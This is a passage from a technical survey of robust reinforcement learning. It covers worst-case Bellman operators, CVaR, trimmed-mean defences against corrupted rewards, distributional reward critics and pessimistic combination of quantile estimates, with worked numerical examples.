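In a task that can end, a constant ρ favours finishing early, because a path with n steps left loses ρ(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which grows with n. Suppose an agent can leave at once for a reward of 1 or take ten steps that pay 0.2 each, with no discounting. The longer path is worth 2, but with ρ = 0.15 its worst case is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, while leaving at once is worth 0.85. The agent leaves at once for any ρ above 1/9, because the longer path is penalised at more steps, regardless of which rewards are doubtful.

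A constant radius for the transitions has a similar effect. Suppose that, with probability σ, nature can replace the next state with the worst one, whatever the current state and action. The backup becomes r + γ(1 − σ)E[V] + γσV_min, where V_min is the lowest value of any state. The last term is the same for every state and action, so in a continuing task the agent learns the same policy as an ordinary agent with discount factor γ(1 − σ). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.05, that discount factor is about 0.94, and the effective horizon shrinks from 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps to about 17.

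The radius has to vary by state and action to change behaviour usefully. Suppose one action has an average reward of 0.8 over 4 observations and another has 0.7 over 400, and let ρ be 1/√n for n observations. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.65, so the agent prefers the second action, which it has observed more often. Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used a radius that shrinks similarly as the agent visits a state more often. They took the minimum over policies close to the agent's own rather than over models of the environment. They proved that the estimates stay below the true values during learning and that the policy still converges to the best one.

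### Uncertain deployment and corrupted data

A worst-case operator does not necessarily protect against corrupted rewards, because robust decision theory assumes that the data are sound and the deployment environment is uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, for example, uses an observed history to build a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, then looks for the policy with the best worst case in that region. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that trains in a simulator and then works in a real environment that differs from it. Reward corruption is the reverse problem, in which the agent will act in the environment that produced the data but some of the records are false.

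In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) make this distinction and call the two problems "not directly comparable". Much of the recent theory leaves out reward uncertainty. Shi and colleagues omit it for simplicity because they regard the transitions as the hard part. In *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiao and Li (2025) assume that the agent knows the reward function.

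A worst-case set covers corruption when the error has a known limit. If every recorded reward is within b of the true one, setting ρ = b puts the true rewards inside the set, so a policy's computed value is a lower bound on its true value. A limit on the rewards themselves also works if the contamination fraction ε is known. For rewards between 0 and 1, an observed mean m is consistent with any true mean from (m − ε)/(1 − ε) to m/(1 − ε) that also lies between 0 and 1.

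That guarantee does not ensure that the agent chooses the better action. In the earlier example with ε = 0.05, the adversary turned true means of 0.52 and 0.48 into observed means of 0.494 and 0.506. The possible true means range from 0.467 to 0.52 for the better action and from 0.48 to 0.533 for the worse one. Each range contains the true mean, but an agent that compares lower limits picks the worse action. Its mean reward is then 0.48, which meets the guarantee but is less than the 0.52 it would have received from the better action.

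When corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, no fixed radius guarantees that the set contains the true means. In the attack with C = 59 from the previous section, ordinary Q-learning was off by 3 for both actions, so the set needs a radius of at least 3.

| Action | True mean reward | Mean observed reward | Worst case with ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| R | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The agent still chooses R. A larger attack would also put the true means outside the set, and no finite radius covers every possible attack.

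A learner could instead let the radius grow with the observed spread of the rewards. This helps if the adversary inflates only the bad action, R. The observed rewards for R then have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 13, while those for L are always 1, so a penalty of a tenth of the standard deviation is enough to make L look better. If the adversary attacks both actions, as in the table, they have the same standard deviation and the penalty doesn't change which one looks better. If the adversary attacks only L, the penalty lowers the estimate for the good action and makes the error larger.

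A worst-case set protects only against errors smaller than its radius, so the estimate at its centre must already be close to the truth. When outliers are unbounded, the learner first needs a better estimate, such as a trimmed mean, and can then put a worst-case set around it that is large enough to cover the remaining error.

### Learning the worst case from samples

Even with clean data, a learner can't simply apply the worst-case operator to the transitions it observes. The value of an observed next state is an unbiased estimate of the nominal average, not of the lowest average over a set. For total variation, the following identity solves this problem:

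min E_P[V] = max over η of { η − E₀[(η − V)₊] − σ(η − V_min) }.

Here E₀ is the average under the nominal model, (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and η ranges from the lowest to the highest value of any state. In the example with next-state values of 10, 6 and 2, η = 10 is best and gives 10 − 2.8 − 0.8 = 6.4, as before. The right-hand side averages only under the nominal model, so recorded transitions are enough to estimate it.

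Robust fitted Q-iteration, which Panaganti and others introduced in 2022, uses this identity for offline learning. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration repeatedly trains a function to predict r + γV(s′) from the recorded state and action. In each round, the robust form first fits a function η(s,a) that maximises the sample version of the right-hand side, then trains Q to predict the reward plus γ times the resulting worst-case value. The recorded reward enters this target unchanged, so a corrupted reward does the same damage as in the ordinary method.

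Robustness of this kind can require either less or more data than ordinary learning. Shi and colleagues studied a learner that can query a simulator at any state and action. For total variation, their bound on the number of samples needed for a given accuracy is never larger than the bound for an ordinary decision process, up to logarithmic factors, and it is smaller by a factor of about σ/(1 − γ) once σ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, it is about ten times smaller. The bound is smaller because values vary less under the worst case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the worst-case model can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), which is about 9 in this example, compared with 100 for an ordinary process.

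The result is less favourable for χ² sets. When σ is around 1, the robust problem needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as the ordinary one, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.99. The shape of the set therefore affects both how much data the learner needs and how cautious it is.

A simulator that can be queried freely is often unavailable. Jiao and Li, in a paper revised in October 2026, learn the total-variation operator from a single stream of experience. Their algorithm changes the observed next state before the update. It keeps the state if its value is low and replaces it with the worst state if its value is above a threshold, which is chosen so that a share σ of the probability moves. It replaces states near the threshold at random. Because the threshold depends on the value function, the algorithm works in stages, estimating thresholds for one value function while using those from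 the previous stage.

The method stores two thresholds and one probability for each state-action pair, so its memory grows with the number of pairs. Storing a full transition model would multiply that by the number of states. The main term of its sample bound is inversely proportional to

μ ε² (1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, σ},

where ε is here the target accuracy rather than the contamination fraction, and μ is how often the rarest state-action pair occurs. This is no worse than the corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning. It still exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ), which ordinary Q-learning cannot avoid either.

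Ghosh and colleagues study an agent that must explore for itself, which is hard because the worst-case model may lead to states the agent rarely sees in training. For χ² sets, they give an algorithm whose sample bound matches the best possible one up to logarithmic factors. For KL sets, their upper bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With five steps, this factor is already about 5 × 10²¹. Their lower bound does not contain it, so it is unclear how hard the problem is. For continuous states, Lu and colleagues adapted the deep Q-network to a worst case over transitions and applied it to portfolio choice with S&P 500 data.

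### CVaR as a worst case

The worst-case approach is closely related to the cautious criteria that distributional learners use. Suppose a return takes the value zᵢ with probability pᵢ. CVaR at level α is the lowest average that nature can produce by changing the probabilities, if it may make each outcome at most 1/α times as likely:

CVaR = min Σ qᵢzᵢ, where 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ pᵢ/α and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The worst-case model assigns as much probability as the limit allows to the lowest return, then to the next lowest, until the probabilities sum to 1. For the ten equally likely returns used earlier, the lowest of which are −20, −5 and 2, a level of α = 0.25 allows each probability to rise from 0.1 to 0.4. The worst case puts 0.4 on −20, 0.4 on −5 and the remaining 0.2 on 2, which gives −9.6, the same CVaR as before. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore robust against any reweighting within that limit.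 It has no protection against outcomes missing from its learned distribution, which is why the slot machine with three lucky plays looked safe.

CVaR of the whole return is much less pessimistic than a worst-case Bellman operator that applies the same limit at every step. Under CVaR, the worst-case model can make a whole sequence of events at most 1/α times as likely. The step-by-step operator allows a factor of 1/α at every step, and these factors multiply. Suppose an endless process pays 0 or 1 at each step depending on a fair coin toss, and the next state records the result. With γ = 0.9, the mean return is 5. At α = 0.5, CVaR is about 4.1. The step-by-step operator can raise the chance of a 0 from 0.5 to 1 at every toss, which makes every reward 0 and gives a value of 0.

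### A distributional update as a robust decision process

Achab and Neu found a worst-case interpretation for a distributional update with no explicit adversary. They summarise each return distribution by two values, a low one Q₁ with probability α and a high one Q₂ with probability 1 − α. After each distributional Bellman update, they choose the two values that minimise the W₂ distance to the updated distribution. The low value is then the updated distribution's CVaR at level α, and the high value is the average of the remaining upper part. Together, these two steps form a γ-contraction, and at its fixed point αQ₁ + (1 − α)Q₂ equals the ordinary value Q.

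The main theorem identifies Q₁ as the worst-case value and Q₂ as the best-case value in a decision process that splits each original state into a low and a high version, which the agent cannot tell apart. Nature chooses the transition probabilities between these versions, but they must average out to the original ones. The theorem covers every deterministic policy, and randomised policies whose actions in a given state all have the same pair of values. The uncertainty set is not rectangular, because the probabilities chosen for the low version of a state limit those available for the high version.

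The coin process shows how much this limit matters. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the fixed point has Q₁ = 4.5 and Q₂ = 5.5. When the agent starts in the low version, nature makes the next toss a 0. After that, the agent is equally likely to be in a low or a high version, so its expected return is the ordinary 5, and Q₁ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

| Criterion, with α = 0.5 | Value of the coin process |
|---|---|
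| Mean return | 5 |
| Low value Q₁ of Achab and Neu | 4.5 |
| CVaR of the return | about 4.1 |
| Worst-case operator with the limit at each step | 0 |

Q₁ is higher than the CVaR of the true return because the update reduces the distribution to two values at every step, which loses some of its spread. The fixed point has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 1.15 for the true return. An agent that relied on Q₁ would underestimate its risk.

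### A robust method that leaves the mean unchanged

Quantile networks can lose spread in a similar way. To counteract this, Zhang, Yang and colleagues introduced RQIQN, a robust version of the implicit quantile network (IQN), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Its adversary changes the targets of the Bellman update to maximise the quantile-fitting loss, not to lower the agent's return, and the learner chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case loss.

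The simplest version lets the adversary move each target Y by at most a distance d. For an estimate θ at level τ, the worst-case loss is the larger of τ(Y + d − θ), from moving the target up, and (1 − τ)(θ − Y + d), from moving it down. These two lines cross at θ = Y + d(2τ − 1), so the worst-case loss is the ordinary quantile loss with every target shifted by d(2τ − 1), plus a constant. Quantiles above the median move up and quantiles below it move down, with levels τ and 1 − τ moving by the same amount.

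With d = 1, the ten quantiles from the earlier example shift by −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to +0.9. Their mean is still 7, so a method can be distributionally robust in the full technical sense without giving pessimistic value estimates. CVaR at level 0.2 falls from −12.5 to −13.3, so the correction makes an agent more cautious only if it chooses actions using the low quantiles rather than the mean.

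Zhang and colleagues tested RQIQN on a simulated boat that had to avoid obstacles in swirling currents. Averaged over five training runs, RQIQN reached the goal in 83% of episodes, compared with 65% for IQN and 67% for an ordinary deep Q-network. Part of the gap with IQN may come from a single bad run. IQN ran out of time in 13% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs, which is about what one failed run and four normal ones would produce. RQIQN also beat IQN on most of the nine Atari games tested, with three runs each. The boat test used disturbed motion and the Atari test used randomly repeated actions, so neither shows how the method handles corrupted rewards.

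It is also unclear whether wider distributions explain the gains. The default version of RQIQN uses a different distance, and the theoretical correction for that distance grows without limit at the extreme quantiles. Zhang and colleagues replaced that correction with a bounded term of the opposite sign. They argue that the corrected quantiles still spread out under their sign convention, but in the loss as printed, the term pulls the fitted quantiles towards the median. On the Atari game Q*bert, this default did better than the version with the shift d(2τ − 1), which follows the theorem exactly. In both versions, the corrections cancel across the quantile levels and leave the mean unchanged.

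## Bellman updates that resist outliers in the rewards

An outlier-resistant Bellman operator supplies the reward estimate that a worst-case set needs at its centre. The learner keeps all the rewards it has recorded for each state and action, estimates their mean with a statistic that a few extreme values cannot move far, and backs up this estimate instead of the latest reward. In their 2024 paper, Maity and Mitra call this a "robust empirical Bellman operator". It involves no minimum over possible models. The Q-learning update becomes

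Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) Q(s,a) + η [r̂(s,a) + γ max Q(S′,a′)],

where r̂(s,a) is the robust estimate, η is the step size and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Maity and Mitra assume a simulator that gives the learner one reward and one next state for every state-action pair in each round. The adversary is the strong kind described earlier, with a budget of ε.

### The trimmed mean

The estimate r̂ comes from a trimmed mean that the statisticians Gábor Lugosi and Shahar Mendelson published in 2021. Suppose the learner has M rewards for one state and action and accepts a probability δ that the estimate fails. It then proceeds as follows:

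1. Split the M rewards into two halves.
2. Sort the first half and find its quantiles at levels ζ and 1 − ζ, where ζ = 8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M. These are the cut-offs.
3. In the second half, raise every reward below the lower cut-off to that cut-off, and reduce every reward above the upper cut-off to that one.
4. Average the second half.

Despite its name, the estimator clips extreme rewards instead of discarding them. It uses one half of the rewards to set the cut-offs and averages the other half, so that the clean rewards in the average don't affect the cut-offs. This makes the proof easier.

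In the earlier attack on the better action L, 95% of the observed rewards are 1 and 5% are −59. Both cut-offs are then 1, so every reward in the second half becomes 1 and the estimate is exactly right. It would still be right if the adversary used −1,000,000 instead of −59. The estimate for R is −1 for the same reason, so the learner chooses L.

### How much the estimator trims

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives ζ = 0.4 + 105/M. The lower cut-off is below the upper one only if ζ is less than one half, which requires more than about 1,050 rewards. At M = 10,000, ζ is 0.41, so the estimator clips everything to the range between roughly the 41st and 59th percentiles, giving a result close to a median. More data makes little difference because ζ never falls below 8ε = 0.4. Maity and Mitra require ε to be below 1/16, the level at which 8ε reaches one half.

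Their accuracy guarantee, as printed, applies once M reaches 2 log(4/δ), or nine rewards in this example. At that point ζ is about 12, but a share can't exceed 1, so a working program needs another rule for small samples, such as the median. The gap between the guarantee's minimum and the sample size the method needs is wider in Q-learning, where the estimate has to be accurate for every state-action pair in every round. To ensure this, Maity and Mitra divide the permitted failure probability δ by 2NT, where N is the number of pairs and T is the number of rounds. With 250 pairs and a million rounds, δ = 0.05 becomes 10⁻¹⁰, and the cut-offs are in the wrong order until each pair has about 5,900 rewards.

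Some of this trimming is necessary because an adversary may place all its planted rewards in the half of the data used to set the cut-offs, making up a fraction 2ε of that half. At ε = 0.05, the cut-offs must therefore lie inside the 10th and 90th percentiles. The rest of the trimming is a safety margin for the proof.

Heavy trimming distorts the estimate when the true rewards are skewed, but not when they are symmetric around their mean. The following estimates assume M = 10,000, ε = δ = 0.05 and no corruption.

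| True rewards | True mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution with mean 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential distribution with mean 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 100 in 4% of plays, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −100 in 3% of plays, otherwise 1 | −2.03 | 1 |

The errors in the last two rows result from protecting against corruption. If the learner must tolerate 5% contamination, it has to allow for the possibility that an adversary planted all the rare rewards. The error for the exponential distribution comes mostly from the safety margin, since cut-offs at the 10th and 90th percentiles would have given about 0.90. In both rows, the bias remains no matter how much clean data the learner collects, as long as ε stays at 0.05.

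### A limit on the estimate itself

The trimmed mean is accurate with high probability, but not with certainty. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error is at most

cσ(√ε + √(log(4/δ)/M)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and c is a constant. In the remaining cases an adversary could make the estimate arbitrarily bad, and a single such estimate in the update could ruin the value table.

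Maity and Mitra therefore limit the estimate as well. If every true reward lies between −B and B, they limit it to ±2B in the first few rounds and afterwards to

± [cB(√(log(4/δ₁)/t) + √ε) + B],

where t is the number of rounds so far and δ₁ is the reduced failure probability. The learner replaces any estimate outside this range with the nearer end. The limit guarantees that no learned value ever exceeds 3cB/(1 − γ) in size. The convergence proof relies on this guarantee, because its bound on the random error from sampled next states works only if the values cannot grow without limit.

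The limit is too loose to improve a typical estimate. A value of c = 20√3, or about 35, is enough for the trimmed mean. With B = 1, ε = 0.05 and the earlier example of 250 pairs and a million rounds, the limit jumps from 2 to about 33 after 49 rounds and then falls towards 8.7. All true rewards lie between −1 and 1, so trimming provides nearly all of the protection against outliers. After the early rounds, the estimates stay within the limit with high probability, and the learner uses them unchanged.

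### The convergence theorem

For a suitably chosen constant step size, the largest error in the value table after T rounds is, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, no more than

D₀/T + B log T √log(NT/δ) / ((1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + B√ε/(1 − γ),

where D₀ is the initial error. The first two terms disappear as T grows, at the rate that Q-learning was already known to achieve on clean rewards. The last term is the permanent effect of the corruption. It accumulates along the return in the same way as a bounded perturbation, with a multiple of B√ε as the error in each reward. The size of the planted rewards does not appear in the bound at all.

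The theorem assumes a finite table, the simulator described above, and a learner that is given ε and B. It also holds for unbounded rewards if their means and standard deviations have known limits, with B as the larger of the two limits.

With c = 20√3, B = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the last term is 77. The true values lie between −10 and 10, so a learner that guessed 0 everywhere would have an error of at most 10. The guarantee improves on that guess only when c√ε is below 1, meaning fewer than one round in 1,200 is corrupt. It correctly describes how the error grows with ε but gives little indication of how large the error will be in practice.

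### Whether the remaining error is of order ε or √ε

The abstract of the 2024 paper gives the unavoidable error as order ε, but the introduction and the theorem give √ε, which is ten times larger at ε = 0.01. The theorem proves the √ε order for both bounded rewards and rewards with finite variance, but the unavoidable order depends on the tails of the true rewards.

In 2024, Maity and Mitra argued informally that the √ε dependence cannot be improved. In a process with one state and one action, learning the value amounts to estimating a mean from corrupted data, for which statisticians had already proved a lower bound of order σ√ε. Their 2026 paper uses two such processes to prove the lower bound given earlier. With probability ε/(4(1 − ε)), the true reward is σ/√ε in the first process and −σ/√ε in the second. Otherwise, it is 0 in both. The adversary corrupts the rewards so that the two processes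 look identical.

For example, with σ = 1 and ε = 0.04, the rare reward is 5 in one process and −5 in the other, with a true probability of just over 1% in each. After corruption, the learner in either process sees 5 in 2% of observations, −5 in another 2% and 0 in the rest. The true means are 0.052 and −0.052, so at γ = 0.9 the true values are 0.52 and −0.52. Any estimate is therefore off by at least 0.52 in one of the two processes.

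This proof requires rare rewards of size σ/√ε, which grow without limit as ε shrinks. If no true reward can exceed B, then σ in this construction is at most B√ε, so the unavoidable error σ√ε is at most Bε. The informal argument of 2024 sets σ equal to B, which is valid for rewards with finite variance but not for rewards within a fixed range.

A learner that knows the range of the rewards can achieve an error of order ε more simply, by clipping every observed reward to the interval from −B to B and taking the ordinary average. The adversary can then change a share ε of the rewards by at most 2B each, so the mean moves by at most 2Bε. For B = 1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.1, compared with a proven bound of 7.7 for the trimmed mean. An error of 0.1 is still enough to reverse the ranking of two actions with similar means, such as 0.52 and 0.48 in the earlier example.

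Between these extremes, the order of the unavoidable error depends on how quickly the tails fall off. Suppose the mean p-th power of the absolute reward is at most 1. A share ε of the rewards can then have size ε^(−1/p) and contribute ε^(1 − 1/p) to the mean. An adversary with a budget of ε can hide that contribution, so the unavoidable error is of order √ε for p = 2, and the exponent of ε approaches 1 as p grows.

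### Learning from a single trajectory

Outside a simulator, an agent sees one state-action pair at a time, and each state depends on the one before. Maity and Mitra extended the method to this setting in September 2025, and a revised version of their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They assume the weaker Huber adversary, which cannot choose which steps to corrupt. The learner keeps a separate list of rewards for each pair and updates only the pair just visited.

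Estimates for rarely visited pairs are unreliable at first, so the extension adds a second, stricter rule for rejecting estimates. During an initial waiting period, the learner uses a reward of 0 for every pair. After that, it applies a shrinking limit like the one above, but replaces an estimate beyond the limit with 0 instead of the nearest permitted value. Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the learner rejects no estimates after the waiting period.

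The waiting period is inversely proportional to μ, the share of steps that the agent spends on the rarest pair. With 250 equally common pairs, a million steps and δ = 0.05, it lasts about 343,000 steps. The formula for the cut-offs is also stricter than before, because the number of corrupted rewards now varies by chance. The trimming share approaches 12ε instead of 8ε, so it can fall below one half only if ε is less than about 4.2%. Even at ε = 0.01, each pair needs about 7,900 rewards before the cut-offs are in the right order, but it has only 4,000 by the end of this run.

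If each state is an independent draw, the error bound is, up to constant factors and with B again the larger limit on means and standard deviations,

D₀/T + B log T √log(NT/δ) / (μ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + B√ε/(μ(1 − γ)).

For a real trajectory, the learner uses only every τ-th step, so that the steps it uses are almost independent. The middle term then grows by a factor of √τ. The spacing τ is the number of steps it takes for the state to become roughly independent of the starting point, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. If that number is ten, a learner with a million steps and δ = 0.05 uses only one step in 260.

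The division by μ in the last term suggests that corruption is much more harmful when some pairs are rare. The lower bound has no such factor, and the division may be an artefact of the proof. The proof adds up reward errors as if every pair received one at every step, although a rare pair receives an error only when the learner updates it.

An upper bound on ε is enough, and the guarantee then holds with that bound in place of ε. If the bound is too high, however, the estimator trims more and distorts skewed rewards more. The learner also needs at least approximate values of μ and the forgetting time, but it does not need bounds on the means and standard deviations of the rewards. In one variant, Maity and Mitra replace the unknown bound with a power of the time step, such as t⁵, which eventually exceeds any constant and exceeds 1,000 by the fourth step.

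Maity and Mitra tested the method on a grid world with 25 states and 10 actions, averaging over 100 runs. Mean rewards lay between 0 and 10, and the adversary shifted 0.1% to 1% of the observed rewards by −10,000. Ordinary Q-learning made large errors, while the robust version settled near the true values. Ordinary Q-learning also performed poorly when the rewards were heavy-tailed, even without an adversary, while the robust version remained stable.

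In three standard test tasks, 10%, 20% or 30% of the rewards for a key event were corrupted. The robust learner again did better than the ordinary one, but these tests do not check the theory directly. At ε = 0.1, the printed formula gives a trimming share above 1, so the simulated learner can't have used it unchanged.

The method has to store every reward it receives. It also needs repeated visits to the same state and action, which are rare when states are continuous, as in robotics.

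### The distributional reward critic

Chen and colleagues use a neural network, the distributional reward critic, to pool rewards from similar situations. "Distributional" here refers to the distribution of a single reward, not of the return. The critic cleans the rewards and passes them to any standard learning algorithm, which can still estimate ordinary means.

Chen and colleagues divide the range of possible rewards into equal intervals. They assume that a perturbation moves a true reward into another interval with a probability that depends only on its original interval. The shift is always a whole number of intervals, so the reward keeps its position within the interval. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 in five intervals of length 2. A true reward of 3.5 lies in the second interval. If the perturbation moves it to the fifth, the agent sees 9.5.

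The network takes the state, action and next state as input and learns the probability that the observed reward falls in each interval. To correct a reward, the learner moves it from its observed interval to the one with the highest predicted probability. In the example, if that is the second interval, the learner subtracts three interval lengths from 9.5 and recovers 3.5 exactly.

This method works only if the true interval is the most frequent one in the observed data, though it doesn't have to contain a majority. For example, if corruption spreads 70% of the rewards evenly across five wrong intervals, the true interval keeps 30% and each wrong one gets 14%. A median would have no guarantee at that level of corruption. The method fails if an adversary moves more than half of the rewards to one wrong interval. The most frequent value can also differ from the mean when the true reward is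 random. Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the state, action and next state together determine the true reward.

The network's training loss is a modified cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. It multiplies each observation's loss by 1 + d/(n − 1), where d is the number of intervals between the most likely interval and the observed one, and n is the total number of intervals. Rare rewards far from the current prediction therefore count up to twice as much. This is useful early in training, when good rewards are rare. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average return was 2,127 with the weighted loss and 852 with the ordinary one.

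The weighting also makes the method more vulnerable to concentrated corruption. Suppose 60% of the rewards are in the true interval and 40% are at the opposite end of the range. While the network predicts the true interval, the loss gives the two groups weights of 0.6 and 0.8, which pushes the prediction towards the wrong interval. Once the prediction switches, the weights become 1.2 and 0.4 and push it back. With corruption at the opposite end, the true interval is a stable prediction only if less than one third of the rewards are corrupted.

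The basic method requires the reward range and the number of intervals in the perturbation, but not the probabilities. A general version estimates the range and the number of intervals. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and chooses among them by comparing their losses, which rise with the number of intervals up to the true number and then level off. It takes the range from the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards in the latest 20 training epochs.

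These percentiles exclude a few outliers, but not outliers that make up 5% of the rewards. If rewards were near 1 and an adversary replaced 5% of them with −10,000, the estimated range would run from −10,000 to about 1. With ten intervals, each would be about 1,000 wide, and the correction would move the planted reward only to about −1,000. The method is therefore suited to perturbations within the normal range of rewards, and the trimmed mean is a better choice when planted rewards can be any size.

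Chen and colleagues tested both versions on four simulated robots, with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and 10% to 70% of rewards perturbed. The 44 wins or ties out of 48 mentioned earlier count any return within 5% of the best as a tie. The general version also won or tied 44 times, while Reward Estimation, the best competitor without prior information, did so 12 times. Reward Estimation trains a network to predict the mean of the observed rewards, which is the wrong target when corruption changes which policy is best.

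These perturbations follow the method's assumptions. A harder test replaced 10% to 40% of rewards with random numbers from the task's whole reward range. The table gives average returns. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the underlying learning algorithm without any correction.

| Task | PPO | Reward Estimation | General reward critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,649 | 2,572 | 2,721 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,030 | 2,324 | 2,388 |
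| Walker2d | 1,929 | 2,235 | 2,238 |
| Reacher | −31.4 | −43.5 | −8.4 |

The critic's advantage is large only on Reacher. When the random replacement rewards lay between −1 and 1, uncorrected PPO scored 2,779 on HalfCheetah and the critic 2,332. With clean rewards, the critic was about 4% behind PPO on Walker2d and level with it or ahead on the other three tasks.

### Trimming both tails is not pessimistic

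A trimmed mean discards both the highest and the lowest rewards, so it underestimates actions with rare large gains and overestimates those with rare large losses. In the earlier table, the action that loses 100 in 3% of plays has an estimated reward of 1, so the learner would choose it over an action that always gives a reward of 0. An agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.2 would choose the safe action.

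Two of the test tasks in the 2026 paper show when each property helps. In CliffWalking, stepping off a cliff gives a reward of −100, but the adversary sometimes reports a large gain instead. If it reports +1,000 in 10% of falls, the mean observed reward is +10, but CVaR at level 0.2 is still −100, so pessimism protects the agent. In Taxi, delivering a passenger gives a reward of 20, but the adversary sometimes reports a large loss. If it reports −1,000 in 10% of deliveries, the mean is −82 and CVaR at level 0.2 is −490, so pessimism makes the error worse. A median-like trimmed mean gives about −100 for the cliff and 20 for the delivery, which are both correct.

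The rule for rejected estimates isn't pessimistic either. When the single-trajectory method lacks reliable data, it uses a reward of 0. In CliffWalking every ordinary step has a reward of −1, so 0 is higher than the true reward of any step before the goal.

A learner can make the trimmed mean pessimistic by subtracting a bound on its error. With c = 20√3, σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the part of the bound due to corruption is 7.7 and does not shrink with more data. If σ is the same for every action, subtracting this part lowers all reward estimates equally, which does not change the agent's choices in a task that never ends. The part due to limited data, cσ√(log(4/δ)/M), is larger for actions with fewer recorded rewards, so subtracting it steers the agent away from those actions.

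## Ways to combine quantile estimates pessimistically

The error bound for a trimmed mean requires known constants and many rewards for the same state and action. A learner that uses neural networks rarely has either, so it usually gauges its error by training several estimators, called heads, and comparing them. If every head learns a return distribution, the learner has a grid of numbers for each action, with one row per head and one column per quantile level. It then needs a rule to reduce the grid to one value or one distribution. Cautious rules for doing this are common in robot control and have recently come into use in language-model training.

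### Across heads and across levels

Suppose the dataset rarely contains an action, and three heads with five quantiles each estimate its return. All five quantiles are 3 in the first head, 5 in the second and 8 in the third. Each head therefore predicts a return with no randomness, and the differences between heads reflect estimation uncertainty. Taking the lowest head gives 3. Applying CVaR within each head leaves its estimate unchanged because its quantiles are all equal.

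Now suppose all three heads estimate (0, 0, 0, 0, 100) for a gamble that appears often in the data. The estimates vary only within each head, which reflects randomness in the return. The lowest mean across heads is still 20, but CVaR at level 0.4, the average of the lowest two quantiles, is 0.

A learner can be pessimistic across heads to lower its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, across quantile levels to lower them for risky actions, or across both.

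### The rules on one example

Let θᵢⱼ be the estimate of head i at level j, with K heads and m levels, and let Qᵢ be the mean of head i. Suppose K = 3 and m = 5, and the heads are

A = (0, 4, 5, 6, 10), B = (1, 3, 6, 8, 12), C = (2, 5, 7, 20, 41).

A and B are sound, with means of 5 and 6. In the first case, corruption raises C's mean to 15. In the second, it lowers C to (−41, −20, 5, 6, 7), with a mean of −8.6. Without C, the average would be 5.5 in both cases.

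| Rule | Formula | C too high | C too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | average of all θᵢⱼ | 8.67 | 0.8 |
| Minimum of head means | minᵢ Qᵢ | 5 | −8.6 |
| Minimum at each level | (1/m) Σⱼ minᵢ θᵢⱼ | 4.8 | −8.6 |
| Pool and truncate | average of all θᵢⱼ except the highest three | 4.75 | −1.5 |
| Mean minus spread | average of Qᵢ − β × standard deviation of Qᵢ, with β = 1 | 4.17 | −5.86 |
| Median at each level | (1/m) Σⱼ medianᵢ θᵢⱼ | 6.2 | 4.8 |
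| CVaR at level 0.4 | average of θᵢⱼ over all heads and the lowest two levels | 2.5 | −8.83 |

Taking the minimum at each quantile level gives a mean no higher than the smallest head mean, because the minimum can come from different heads at different levels. Here it comes from head A at four levels and head B at the second, which gives (0, 3, 5, 6, 10).

Both minima ignore C when it is too high but reproduce its error in full when it is too low. A minimum therefore protects against overestimates but not against underestimates, which can lower it without limit. The same applies to truncation from above, subtracting the spread and CVaR. Truncation does better than the minimum in this example only because it averages C with the other heads.

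If one of three heads is corrupted, the median at each level always lies between the two sound values, so the estimate stays between 4.8 and 6.2, the two values in the table, whatever numbers C contains. This guarantee fails once two heads are corrupted. The median is also not pessimistic. If the heads' estimates are symmetric around the true value, so is their median, and a learner that picks the action with the highest median will still tend to overestimate its value.

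A compromise is to use a low-ranking head other than the lowest. With ten heads and independent, normally distributed errors, the second-lowest estimate is on average 1.00 standard deviations below the truth, versus 1.54 for the lowest. It stays bounded even if one head is falsely low or up to eight are falsely high, however large the errors.

### Truncated quantile critics

Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues introduced the pool-and-truncate rule in *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, as a method called truncated quantile critics (TQC). They objected that taking the minimum over heads discards every estimate except the lowest and allows only coarse control, because the number of heads must be a whole number.

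In each update, TQC pools all the networks' quantiles for the next state and action, sorts them and drops the highest. Each remaining value z gives a target r + γz, and every network learns the quantiles of this shared set of targets. TQC builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and its targets also include SAC's bonus for varied behaviour. In the standard setting, five networks produce 25 quantiles each, and TQC drops the highest ten of these 125 values (8%), an average of two per network. The policy maximises the average of all the quantiles, including the highest, because the networks have already learned from truncated targets.

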